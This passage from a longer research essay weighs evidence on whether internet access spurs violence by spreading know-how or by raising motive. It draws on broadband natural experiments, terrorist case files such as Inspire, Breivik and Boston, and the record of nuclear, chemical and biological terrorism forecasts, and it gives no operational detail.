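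The study's main weakness is its use of terrain as an instrument for broadband access. Flat counties tend to be more urban, and anything else that changed differently in flat and hilly counties during those years could be mistaken for an effect of broadband. When Chan and colleagues compared different counties within a single year, an extra provider appeared to raise hate crime by 67% to 271%, depending on the year, with no significant effect in 2001. When they followed the same counties over time, the estimate fell to 21%. This large drop suggests that flat and hilly counties differed in ways the controls had missed, and some of those differences may still affect the lower estimate.

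Whatever its size, the effect almost certainly came from changes in people's motives. Most hate crimes are assaults, threats and vandalism, which require no instructions, and fewer than 2% are murders, robberies or burglaries. Chan and colleagues mention online training as a possible route, citing the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, but they do not test this with their data.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

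About a million refugees arrived in Germany in 2015 and 2016. *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) matched 3,335 anti-refugee incidents over 111 weeks to 4,466 municipalities. Two-thirds of the incidents were property damage at refugees' homes, 534 were assaults, and 225 were arson.

The researchers measured anti-refugee feeling online each week by counting posts about refugees on the Facebook page of the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a party opposed to immigration. They then tested whether, in weeks with many such posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where more residents used the page. Between a quiet week and one of strong feeling, attacks rose more in a municipality with many users than in one with a typical number, and the difference was about 35% of the average attack rate. The AfD's share of the vote did not explain this difference. The results were similar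 when the researchers counted fans of the chocolate spread Nutella as a politically neutral measure of Facebook use.

Müller and Schwarz used service interruptions to test whether people in places with heavy Facebook use simply react more strongly to the news. Attacks no longer followed the posts during eight Facebook outages, or when a municipality lost its internet connection. On average, attacks were 70% lower during severe local outages.

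The local-outage result rests on very little data. The dataset has only 313 municipality-weeks with a severe outage. It averages about one incident per 149 municipality-weeks, so if the affected places and weeks were typical, about two incidents would be expected during the outages. The difference between two attacks and none could easily be luck. Müller and Schwarz tried 500 sets of randomly placed outages and found that 97% gave a weaker result than the real ones. This supports their finding, but a test on so few incidents is still fragile. The Facebook failures affected the whole country and so covered many more incidents, but there were only eight failures.

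Other evidence points to motive. Posts about Muslims or the European Union did not predict attacks on refugees. The link between posts about refugees and attacks weakened in weeks when the European football championship, the Brexit vote or Donald Trump's election drew news coverage away from refugees. Müller and Schwarz argue that Facebook spread existing hatred and pushed some people into acting on it, not that it created the hatred. The version they published in 2021 adds that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports.

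The timing makes know-how an unlikely explanation. Someone who learned to start a fire in March still knows how in April, even if the connection is down, whereas propaganda and encouragement stop arriving when the service fails. An effect that comes and goes from week to week therefore probably works through motive. Because know-how outlasts an outage, outages are also a poor way to look for its effects.

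### Sex crime and recruitment

Norway's government extended broadband in stages between 2000 and 2008 because its budget could not cover every area at once. *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2013) used the staggered timing as a natural experiment and found that internet use substantially increased reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes.

Bhuller and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise. Victims might have become more willing to report crimes, the internet might have brought offenders and victims into contact, or it might have made some people more likely to offend. They found no sign that changes in reporting explained the rise, but they did find evidence that the internet directly affected people's propensity to offend, possibly through pornography. This direct effect concerns motive, and contact between offenders and victims is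 closer to the step of reaching a target, so neither has much to do with technical instructions.

The Norwegian result may not hold elsewhere. *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime Offenses* used technical quirks in Germany's broadband network in a similar way and found the opposite effect, with internet exposure acting as a substitute for sex crime. Changes in reporting and in contact between offenders and victims did not explain that result either. Since similar methods gave opposite results in two wealthy European countries, an estimate from one country is not a reliable guide to the effect in another.

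*Transnational Terrorism and the Internet*, a study of Tunisia, comes closer to Benson's subject. It matched census data to Islamic State personnel records and found that internet access helped the group recruit Tunisians to fight abroad. The study used lightning strikes as its instrument because they affect how much internet access an area has. But lightning also varies with terrain and climate, which could affect recruitment through local jobs and incomes, so this comparison has the same kind of weakness as the one based on slope.

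Benson's claim that the internet does not strengthen transnational groups seems too broad given this result. The result is more consistent with his point about safe havens, because the Tunisian recruits were joining an organisation that held territory, where they could learn from experienced fighters in person.

### What motive and know-how change

The 1/*q* rule limits what better instructions can add, but motive has no such limit. If propaganda doubles the number of people with intent, and the newcomers are as capable as the people already trying, it can double every kind of attack, including those that need no skill.

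Instructions and propaganda also call for different remedies. If every bomb manual had vanished from the web in 2001, the racist websites would have remained, and American hate crime would probably have risen about as much. Removing the propaganda might have prevented some of those crimes, even with the manuals still online. When violence rises after broadband arrives, the internet may therefore be the cause even if the published instructions are not.

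Readers can make the same mistake with records of individual extremists. Mahmood and Jetter cite a database of people radicalised in the United States. Of the 495 people with data on the role of media, 252 were radicalised in substantial part by the internet or other media. Of the 156 with data on how they carried out their plots, 44% used the internet to do so. But that use can include booking a van or messaging a friend as well as reading instructions for making a weapon, and Benson points out that most people now use the internet for most things.

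If internet access increased violence by spreading know-how, attacks that need technical skill should increase faster than simple ones, a larger share of devices should work, and the change should last after people lose access. None of the natural experiments tested these predictions. They measured mostly assaults, vandalism and sexual offences, so a few extra bombings by people who had found good instructions would have barely changed the results.

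The effect on motive still matters for more difficult weapons, because the number of attacks depends on how many people have intent, multiplied by the share who choose the weapon and the share of those who can build it. If broadband increased the number of people with intent by 21%, and the newcomers were as skilled and as likely to choose bombs as everyone else, bombings would also rise by 21%, even with no new bomb-making instructions. The people behind the extra hate crimes were probably less skilled and less likely to choose bombs. They mostly acted alone and committed crimes, such as painting a slogan on a refugee hostel, that take far less preparation than building a working bomb.

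## What attackers did with instructions they found online

Unlike the broadband studies, police files, trial records and interviews can show what an attacker read, what he built and whether it worked. Some also show where he got stuck. These sources cover only a few hundred people, and almost nobody who read a recipe and lost interest, but they give the closest available view of the gap between finding instructions and making a weapon work.

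### What manuals leave out

Michael Kenney went to Britain and Spain in 2007 to study how Islamist militants learn their skills. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (Kenney, 2008) draws on court records and interviews with 57 people in Britain and 31 in Spain, including police officers, intelligence analysts, Muslim activists and a few militants.

Kenney borrows the ancient Greek terms *techne*, abstract technical knowledge that is the same everywhere, and *metis*, practical skill that includes cunning and a feel for how things work in a particular place. *Techne* is much like explicit knowledge, and *metis* is close to tacit knowledge. Kenney's short article *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (National Institute of Justice, 2010) gives the example of two of the 11 September hijackers, who had trained in Afghanistan and fought in Bosnia. They struggled to rent a flat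 in California and to learn English, so men who had lived in Germany for years took over their roles as pilots.

Kenney concludes that online manuals spread techne, technical knowledge that can be written down, but did not replace training. Part of his evidence comes from officials he spoke to. One, a former London police officer, compared building a bomb from the internet with assembling furniture for the first time from the leaflet in the box. Better evidence comes from the trial of the men arrested in 2004 for planning to bomb targets around London. They had made two test devices. One exploded and the other didn't, so they learned something about their plans that they couldn't have learned from a manual.

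Kenney also spent most of a day going through several online manuals with an explosives adviser to the British and American governments. The adviser estimated that four or five recipes were "rubbish" for every one that worked, so a beginner choosing at random would have at best a one-in-five chance of picking a sound one. A novice couldn't tell the good recipes from the bad, and anyone who could probably didn't need the manual. But the adviser thought a competent person could make something dangerous from the good ones, and Kenney warns that the sample is too small to be conclusive.

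Some of Kenney's evidence fits his conclusion less well. The bombers who struck Casablanca in 2003 and a Cairo bazaar in 2005 reportedly worked from downloaded instructions. Kenney replies that such bombs have had limited destructive effect, but his own report puts the dead in Casablanca at 45. He also notes that nobody has published whether these bombers practised first. The cases support his conclusion only if they did, because otherwise the instructions alone were enough to kill dozens of people.

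Kenney's interviewees disagreed about how hard terrorism is, mostly because some were talking about shootings, which they called easy, and others about bombs, which they called hard. Both kinds of attack are common. In the figures Kenney cites for 1998 to 2004, attackers used explosives in about half of terrorist attacks worldwide and firearms in about 30%.

Practice makes a weapon more likely to work, but it also makes the attacker more likely to get caught. Setting off test bombs attracts attention, and according to Kenney, some trainers let students fire a weapon or detonate a device only on the last day. Kenney (2010), in *Beyond the Internet*, suggests that al-Qaeda made little use of online training because it had limited value, not because the group had overlooked it.

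### Sixty-one cases aimed at the United States

Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet*, reviewed 61 cases of Islamist terrorism targeting the United States since 11 September 2001. They found that the internet helped in some respects but was "scarcely ever" necessary. Plotters used email, but they had their most important conversations face to face. Some looked up targets online that they could have found in a phone book. Those who looked for accomplices online usually ended up in contact with the FBI instead.

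Several plotters searched for bomb-making information, but according to Mueller and Stewart, only the Boston Marathon bombers used it to build a working bomb. By their count, Islamist extremists killed 19 people in the United States over those years, three in the Boston bombing and 16 in shootings.

Some attackers in these cases had training and still failed. Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, had received explosives instruction from al-Qaeda in Pakistan and had emailed himself nine pages of notes. He still couldn't make the explosives properly, and he sent increasingly urgent requests for help to a contact abroad, at an address intelligence agencies were already watching. The man who tried to bomb Times Square in 2010 had several weeks of training in Pakistan and built a car bomb that never exploded. Kenney is probably right that practice matters, and a short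 course seems to have been a poor substitute for experience.

Only a minority of the review's 61 cases tested whether someone could follow online instructions to build a bomb. Some plotters wanted to use guns. Others worked with an FBI informant, or the police arrested them before they had obtained any materials. The failure rate among people who seriously tried is therefore unknown, and it can't be inferred from the one success in 61 cases.

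### What convicted British terrorists did online

In *What Are the Roles of the Internet in Terrorism?*, Gill, Corner and colleagues (2015) studied a larger group of 227 people whom British courts had convicted of terrorist offences since 1990, or who had died carrying out an attack in Britain. They coded news reports and court documents, and left out Irish republicans because the press rarely reported what they did online.

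Just over half of the offenders (54%) had used the internet to learn about some aspect of what they planned, and from 2012 the figure was 76%. About a third (32%) had used online material to prepare for an attack, and one in ten had used it to get past an obstacle in their planning. The number of offenders did not surge as internet use spread, and it followed the introduction of new police powers more closely.

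Offenders who used or planned to use a home-made bomb were 3.34 times as likely to have learned online as other offenders, and those who used one in an actual attack were 4.57 times as likely. People who chose arson or unarmed assault were less likely to have learned online, and so were members of a cell, who could draw on one another's skills. But people who had been to a training camp were more likely to have learned online, which suggests that the internet was not simply a substitute for the camps.

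These multiples make the differences sound larger than they are because they compare odds, not percentages. For example, 83% of those who plotted against government targets had learned online, and Gill and colleagues described them as 4.5 times as likely as the others to have done so. As a ratio of odds, 4.5 implies that about 52% of the others had learned online, which is a substantial difference but far less than fourfold.

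On success, the best evidence is an earlier study of lone attackers by Gill and Corner, which Gill and colleagues summarise. Those who prepared with online tools were significantly less likely to kill or injure anyone, although they more often chose crowded, unprotected targets. It is tempting to conclude that online instructions are useless or worse. But people mostly look for instructions when they are attempting something difficult, and difficult attacks usually fail. An invented example shows how far this can mislead:

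| Attackers | Number | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers who read instructions | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| Bombers who did not | 20 | 1 (5%) |
| Knife and gun attackers who read instructions | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Knife and gun attackers who did not | 90 | 54 (60%) |

Here the instructions double a bomber's chance of success and make no difference to anyone else. Yet only 16% of all readers succeed, compared with 50% of non-readers. A fair test would compare readers and non-readers with similar skills who attempted the same kind of attack, but the British data are too limited for that. Online preparation may also have given the police more chances to step in.

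"Learning online" is also a loose category. *Same Kind of Different* (Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson, 2017), a reply to a later version of the British study, asks whether crude searches and bulk downloads count as learning. One man in the British data had 17,779 files of ideological material, more than anyone could properly read. A bomber may also go online to check something someone has already told him. If one member of a cell downloads a manual and hands out copies, the others leave no trace online, which could explain part of the difference between cells and lone attackers.

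### Inspire

In 2010, al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen launched *Inspire*, an English-language online magazine. Its editors wanted to reach sympathisers in the West who could no longer easily travel to a training camp, and they published instructions alongside sermons, interviews and calls to attack.

Conway, Parker and Looney, in *Online Jihadi Instructional Content*, counted 34 instructional guides in the 15 issues of the magazine published up to spring 2016. Twelve were about bombs, and the rest covered subjects such as target choice, firearms and secure communication. The bomb guides had the most pictures, averaging almost 32 each, compared with 10 in the gun guides. The pictures seem intended to show some of what an instructor would have shown in person. An earlier magazine from the same group had carried seven guides, four of them about physical exercise and none about bombs.

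The strongest official claim for the magazine's effect comes from MI5, Britain's domestic security service. It told Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (2014) that people involved in at least seven of the ten attacks planned in Britain since 2010 had read *Inspire*. MI5 judged that the magazine had "significantly enhanced the capability" of individuals in four of the ten, which is a much stronger claim than saying they had a copy. So in at least three plots, people read the magazine without gaining much from it.

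MI5 did not publish the evidence behind this judgement, so outsiders can't tell whether "enhanced" means that a plotter could not have managed without the magazine or that it saved him a little time. *Inspire* was also not especially common among extremists. It was not among the 20 files that appeared most often in a London police database of about 3,000 items of seized terrorist material.

The cases most often linked to *Inspire* had very different outcomes:

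| Case | Link to the magazine | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| José Pimentel, New York, 2011 | Worked from its bomb instructions | Police arrested him before any attack |
| Naser Jason Abdo, Texas, 2011 | Had its instructions and bomb components | Arrested before any attack; life sentence |
| Boston Marathon, 2013 | The surviving bomber said they had followed it | Two bombs killed three people |
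| *Charlie Hebdo*, Paris, 2015 | It had put the newspaper's editor on a target list | Gunmen killed 12 people |
| San Bernardino, California, 2015 | US prosecutors linked it to the attack | Gunfire killed 14 people; a bomb left at the scene did not explode |
| New York transit passage, 2017 | The bomber reportedly said he had followed it | The bomb killed nobody |

Boston is the only one of these cases in which a bomb killed anyone. The evidence that *Inspire* influenced the Paris attack is that it had named a victim, which required no technical skill. The magazine may well have persuaded some readers to attack and influenced their choice of target while making few of them competent bomb-makers. Because it mixed propaganda with instructions, knowing that a plotter read it isn't enough to tell which part mattered.

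### Columbine, London, Oslo and Boston

Four well-known attacks show how much else a bomber needed, and how differently things could go for people who had all read instructions.

On 20 April 1999 Eric Harris and Dylan Klebold, two students at Columbine High School in Colorado, placed two large home-made bombs in the school cafeteria, where nearly 500 students were about to have lunch. They had planned for about a year, had wages from part-time jobs, and had built and tested small devices. Harris had also written about home-made bombs on his own website. They had intended a bombing, but neither of the large bombs exploded. The pair then shot dead 12 students and a teacher, using guns that older acquaintances had bought for them or sold to them. Some of their smaller bombs went off but killed nobody. It is hard to say whether bad instructions or bad workmanship caused the large bombs to fail,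 but practice with small devices had evidently not prepared them to build large ones.

That same month David Copeland, a British neo-Nazi, set off three nail bombs in London, killing three people and injuring 129. According to Gill and colleagues, he downloaded a manual in April 1997, found it "too complex" and gave up. In June 1998 he downloaded another, failed again with an ambitious device and then settled for a simpler one. He had no training or accomplices, and the process took him two years. This is fairly good evidence that online material made a difference, because his progress stopped without usable instructions and resumed with them. But he lived in London, so the web may only have saved him a trip to a library or bookshop.

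Anders Breivik, a Norwegian far-right extremist, got further working alone than almost any other attacker. On 22 July 2011 he exploded a car bomb in Oslo's government quarter, killing eight people. He then killed 69 more at a youth camp on the island of Utøya, nearly all by shooting. He had planned four bombs and completed one. Breivik had savings, an isolated rented farm and no job, and he worked on the bomb full time for more than two months.

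A few days into the work, the instructions Breivik had downloaded for one step did not work. He wrote that he began to panic and lose heart. After three days he found an online video that showed another way to do the step, and it worked. Gill and colleagues contrast this with Copeland, who had to scale down his plans when he got stuck twelve years earlier, and suggest that better online material explains the difference. It may, but Breivik also had more money, more time and a place to work undisturbed. The comparison covers only two men, and the details of Breivik's setback come from his own account. He also claimed to belong to a secret network, but police and the Oslo court found no evidence that it existed.

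The evidence about the Boston Marathon bombing of 15 April 2013 is more disputed. The brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people and injured more than 260 with two bombs they placed near the finishing line. Dzhokhar told FBI agents that they had built the bombs from instructions in *Inspire*, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2013) cited the magazine's first issue in its indictment.

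Other evidence suggests that the brothers had help. ABC News reported that an FBI laboratory analysis found the bombs were more sophisticated than the magazine's design. In May 2014, prosecutors told the court that investigators had found no explosive residue in the brothers' homes or three vehicles, "strongly suggesting" that someone else had built the bombs or helped build them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tsarnaevs may have had help in Boston Marathon attack, prosecutors say* (2014). Tamerlan had also spent six months in Russia in 2012, and the authorities asked whether he had trained there.

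But prosecutors did not identify a bomb-maker. The missing residue could also mean that the bombs were built in a workshop investigators never found, and the improvements could have come from other websites or from trial and error. At the trial, prosecutors presented Dzhokhar's copies of *Inspire* as evidence of his beliefs. The Intercept (2015) reported that prosecutors used the magazine and recorded sermons to argue that he had largely radicalised himself online, while his lawyers blamed his brother's influence.

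If the Tsarnaevs worked alone, they showed that two amateurs with a magazine and an internet connection could bomb a major public event. If they had expert help, none of Mueller and Stewart's 61 cases includes a working bomb that amateurs built from web instructions alone. The public evidence, mainly Dzhokhar's statement and the lack of a named accomplice, suggests that the brothers worked alone, but it isn't conclusive.

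### Who is missing from the files

Case files cover only people who attacked or whom the police caught. They leave out anyone who downloads a recipe, can't understand it and gives up. Copeland gave up this way in 1997, then tried again in 1998. If he hadn't tried again, nobody would have counted him as a would-be bomber who gave up because the manual was bad. Mueller and Stewart likewise leave out plots that the authorities disrupted too early to bring terrorism charges.

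This gap matters for the 1/*q* rule, which depends on the share of all people with intent who could already find workable instructions. Almost everyone who has built a bomb had instructions from somewhere, so records of bombers will show a share close to 100% whether instructions are scarce or plentiful. To learn how many people were held back by a lack of instructions, researchers would need to find people who wanted to build a bomb but never began.

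Possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is itself a crime in Britain, so some offenders are probably in the British sample because police found a manual on their computer. This raises the share who appear to have learned online. Gaps in press coverage lower it, because Gill and colleagues could record a "yes" only where a source mentioned online activity. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

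Finding a manual in a search is also weak evidence that the attacker needed it. The same limitation applies to the 34 cases in the Justice Department's 1997 report. It would help to know how many extremists who never plotted anything owned the same material. If seven in ten of them had also read *Inspire*, finding readers in seven of ten plots would not be evidence that the magazine had an effect. MI5 itself cautioned that not everyone who views extremist media goes on to commit violence.

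Timelines are more informative than lists of files because they show whether a plot stalled, what the plotter looked for and whether the answer helped him continue. Judged this way, the internet did help both Copeland and Breivik. It may also have helped the one in ten British offenders who used online material to overcome an obstacle, though some of them would have found another way. Gill and colleagues think that their data could not support this analysis across the whole sample, and that researchers would need access to the hard drives of convicted terrorists.

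### Knives and vehicles

While bomb instructions were becoming easier to find, many attackers turned to weapons that require little instruction. Petter Nesser and Anne Stenersen (Perspectives on Terrorism, 2014) compiled a list of 93 well-documented jihadist plots in Western Europe from 1994 to 2013. The share involving knives or firearms rose from 7.3% in 2001–2007 to 33% in 2008–2013, while the share involving home-made bombs fell from 78% to 65%.

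The change is clearer in attacks that went ahead. Before 2008 there was one with knives or firearms, and afterwards there were seven. Attackers also launched six bombings in the later period, and by Nesser and Stenersen's count none caused casualties. They think plotters shifted mainly to avoid detection. The numbers are small, and the researchers counted every weapon that plotters had discussed, which may overstate the more ambitious ones. But *Inspire* began printing bomb guides in the middle of the later period, and Europe did not see a run of successful bombings.

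The murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in Woolwich, London, in May 2013 fits the pattern. According to BBC News' *Woolwich murder*, Michael Adebolajo and Michael Adebowale drove a car into him and then hacked him to death. The Intelligence and Security Committee reported that Adebowale first came to MI5's attention in 2011 because of his interest in extremist media online. That media may have strengthened his wish to kill, but the method required no technical knowledge.

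Terrorist groups began to encourage such attacks. The Islamic State's official English-language magazines published advice on knives, vehicles and arson but not on bomb-making, though its supporters shared older al-Qaeda bomb recipes. In July 2016 a man drove a lorry through a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, far more than died in any bombing linked to *Inspire*.

An attacker who will settle for a knife or a van doesn't need to find instructions or get a weapon to work, so better recipes cannot raise the chance of success. Taking recipes away also achieves less when attackers can switch to simpler weapons. In August 2017 a cell in Catalonia, in north-eastern Spain, blew up its bomb factory while making explosives. The next day its surviving members attacked with vehicles and knives and killed 16 people. The accident did not stop the cell from attacking, though it may have saved lives,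 because the explosives would probably have killed more people.

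## Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons: published knowledge and the record

Better manuals add little to an attack with a van or a knife. The larger fear was that published science would let small groups build weapons that only governments had been able to make. Several prominent people made forecasts based on that fear, and enough time has passed to check most of them.

### Forecasts and outcomes

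Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote the best-known warning, *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He argued that the weapons of mass destruction of the twentieth century had needed rare materials, secret information or large-scale activities. He expected that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would not need large facilities or rare materials, so individuals and small groups could cause disasters with knowledge alone. The essay is hard to score because it is more a warning than a dated forecast. In the 26 years since, no individual or small group is known to have caused mass destruction with any of the three technologies.

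In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005), 85 security specialists estimated the chance of four kinds of attack anywhere in the world for Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The nuclear question covered attacks by governments as well as terrorists. The other three covered only terrorist attacks that killed many people or, for a "dirty bomb" that scatters radioactive material, affected a major part of a city.

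| Attack | Within 5 years: average (median) | Within 10 years: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Major biological attack | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Major chemical attack | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Dirty bomb | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

None of these attacks had happened by 2024, according to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024). Insurgents in Iraq did add chlorine to truck bombs in 2007, but the explosives seem to have caused most of the deaths.

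A decade without an attack disproves only the forecasts of respondents who were certain, such as the four who gave a nuclear attack within ten years a 100% chance. It is consistent with an estimate of 29%. If the four risks are independent, the group's average answers imply a 20% chance of ten years with no attack of any kind, and the medians imply 33%. (Lugar cautioned that the risks are not independent. His own combined estimate, a risk of up to 70%, leaves at least a 30% chance of no attack.) A sceptic who gave each kind of attack a 2% chance would have put the chance of a quiet decade at 92%. The outcome was therefore about three to five times as likely on the sceptic's figures as on the experts', which is real but not overwhelming evidence for the sceptic's view. If the risk had stayed at the same level until 2024, the experts' figures would give only a 5% to 12% chance of nineteen years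 without an attack.

The experts did worse when asked for a number of countries instead of a probability. Their median forecast was two new nuclear-armed countries within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. The only new one has been North Korea, which held its first nuclear test in 2006. Three of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question predicted fewer than two.

The respondents' high estimates may reflect bias. In 2005 the journalist Carl Bialik suggested that arms experts are naturally inclined to overstate risk because it makes their expertise more valuable (quoted in Baxter, Booker and Scouras 2024, appendix). Some respondents may also have been guessing. Booker and colleagues found that about 12% of the probability answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in the band on either side, and people often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Lugar,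 who wanted to draw attention to the subject, warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but many who later cited his numbers left the warning out.

In December 2008 a commission led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent forecast that, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Graham told senators that this meant a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon (*Statement of Senator Bob Graham*). The commission repeated the forecast in January 2010 (Commission on the Prevention of Weapons of Mass Destruction Proliferation and Terrorism, 2010).

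No attack like the one the commission had in mind took place. The Syrian government killed hundreds of people with sarin, a nerve agent, in August 2013, but that was a state using its own arsenal in a civil war. Earlier that year two Americans, in separate cases, posted letters containing ricin to President Obama and other officials, and harmed nobody. The letters could count as an attack under a literal reading of the forecast, which did not require any deaths. The forecast's "unless" is a bigger problem for scoring, because anyone can credit five years without such an attack to the world's efforts. The commission called its assessment unanimous, but one member, Henry Sokolski, criticised the prediction, according to the Arms Control Association.

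The British astronomer Martin Rees predicted that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Much like Joy, he reasoned that by then thousands or even millions of people would be capable of causing a biological catastrophe. In 2017, the psychologist Steven Pinker bet him $400 that this would not happen.

Covid-19 killed more than enough people to meet the terms of the bet, but its origin is in dispute. In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed that Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The science writer Matt Ridley, who favours the leak theory, checked the list shortly before the deadline and found none that had, so Pinker won. In *Betting men*, a letter to the Spectator, Pinker (2024) accepted that his win did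 not settle the scientific question, and he had told Ridley that he put the chance of a leak at 60%. Rees also thought the odds had shifted towards a leak.

If Covid started in a laboratory, Rees was right about "bioerror". But a laboratory leak would still be poor evidence that published instructions are dangerous, because the people who made the mistake would have been trained virologists at a specialist institute.

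### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, hired newcomers to test how far the open literature would take them toward designing one. Officials were worried about the "Nth country", whichever state would be next to get the bomb.

The National Security Archive (2025) has published what the government has released about the experiment. David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates in physics, began it in the spring of 1964. Robert Selden joined them a year later, and Pipkorn left in 1966. They could use published literature and the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all classified information. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that a member's facial expression would not reveal anything.

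After about three person-years of work, they had a paper design for a bomb that was too big for a missile but small enough for a lorry or an aeroplane. They had chosen the harder of the two basic types, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two laboratory scientists who reviewed the work said that the government of a real Nth country might have cared more about quick results.

Whether the bomb would have worked is still partly secret. Dobson remembered a senior colleague, James Frank, telling the pair that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. But in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) points out that in the few readable lines of the laboratory's technical review, the reviewers call confidence in the expected explosive power unwarranted. He concludes that there is no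 evidence the design was a success, and suspects that three new physicists lacked some of the necessary skills.

Records released since then weaken his case a little. Frank told official audiences that the experiment had succeeded, and a State Department memo described the design as "workable". But Frank worked for the laboratory that ran the experiment, and nobody built the bomb. He also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Still, a country or a well-funded group could probably hire people as good. Secrecy about design therefore seems to have been a weak barrier already by 1967, nearly thirty years before most people had heard of the web.

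### Why fissile material is the bottleneck

A bomb design is explicit knowledge and can be copied for free. A bomb also needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the fissile materials that sustain the chain reaction, and these can't be copied. The Nth Country papers give a rough idea of the difference in effort. Two or three people produced the design, while the reactor and processing plants to supply the plutonium were typically estimated to cost $60 million, roughly $600 million in today's money, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred staff. An operation of that size is also hard to hide.

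According to Lugar's report, it is virtually impossible for terrorists to make fissile material. About three-quarters of his respondents thought that terrorists would most likely try to buy a weapon or the material on the black market. The respondents were almost evenly divided over whether a terrorist group was more likely to get a complete weapon, for which it would need no design, or to build one from material it had obtained.

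The 1/*q* rule implies that better designs can add little. Suppose half of all groups that wanted a bomb could produce a workable design, and one in a thousand could get the material. Giving every group a perfect design would at most double the number of bombs, from one for every 2,000 groups to one for every 1,000, while giving every group the material could multiply the number by a thousand. The design matters mainly after a theft, when a group has the material and needs to know how to make a bomb from it. Selden, looking back after 11 September 2001, thought that terrorists could develop a weapon if they were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

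In March 1979 the US government went to court to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on hydrogen bomb design. Howard Morland, who wrote it, was a freelance writer opposed to nuclear weapons. The government argued that the article would speed the spread of nuclear weapons by helping foreign powers, according to a newspaper report from the time, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*. Judge Robert Warren granted the ban. He feared that a mistaken ruling against the government could "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", as Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* records. While the magazine appealed, other publications printed their own accounts. The government dropped the case, and The Progressive ran the article that November.

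Nearly half a century later, nobody has shown that any country built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help. India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested one, but both had large state programmes and had already exploded simpler nuclear devices. The case is a weak test of what publication can do, because none of the articles gave precise details of how to design a weapon, but it is a better test of how well officials judged the danger. The Nth Country team, after three years on the subject, saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without test explosions, so a magazine article was never likely to supply what a country lacked.

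Published information helped people make nuclear threats sound convincing. The Department of Justice told Congress in 1997 that it knew of about 117 threats since 1970 to set off a nuclear device, a little over four a year. About half included sketches, phrases or other details taken from public sources, including thrillers. As far as the Department knew, nobody had ever used published information to build a device that produced a nuclear explosion. There is no sign that most of the people who made these threats had tried to build anything, so the 117 threats are not a count of failed attempts.

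### Chemical and biological attacks

Chemical and biological weapons need less equipment than a nuclear programme, so skill could matter more. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo tried both in the early 1990s. *Tacit Knowledge*, an essay by Abi Olvera based on her interviews with biosecurity specialists, reports that the cult had an estimated $1 billion and a staff that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists.

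The cult sprayed what it believed to be anthrax from a rooftop in Tokyo and harmed nobody. It had started with a strain that does not cause serious disease, and then made several more mistakes in preparing and spraying it. Olvera attributes the failure to missing tacit knowledge, since the cult's specialists were qualified but had no experience of these particular steps. This probably explains most of the failure, but the cult also failed to get the right strain.

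Aum had more success with chemical weapons. It built a plant to make sarin and released the nerve agent in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people, and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing at least 13 and injuring thousands. The two attacks killed far fewer people than the lorry driver in Nice did. The chemical and biological programmes had the same leader, money and intent, but despite those resources Aum's chemical weapons worked poorly and its biological weapons failed completely.

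One reader of Olvera's essay, who had worked with DNA, called Aum's case "freakish incompetence" and thought that college-level training covers most of the techniques she describes. As a counterexample, the reader cited the Rajneeshee commune in Oregon, whose members contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella in 1984 to influence a local election. The attack made 751 people ill but killed nobody. It shows that a small group can carry out a biological attack with a common germ and modest skills, but the outbreak was far less severe than the epidemic that Rees feared.

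The deadliest biological attack of recent decades probably came from an expert. In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax for years at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the training, equipment and bacteria, and did not need published instructions.

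Joy had written a year earlier that the world was lucky that Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. Kaczynski killed three people with home-made bombs over 17 years. If Ivins was guilty, he was close to the case Joy had imagined. The letters killed five people, but they also forced postal and government buildings to close and frightened the country, so the death toll understates the damage.

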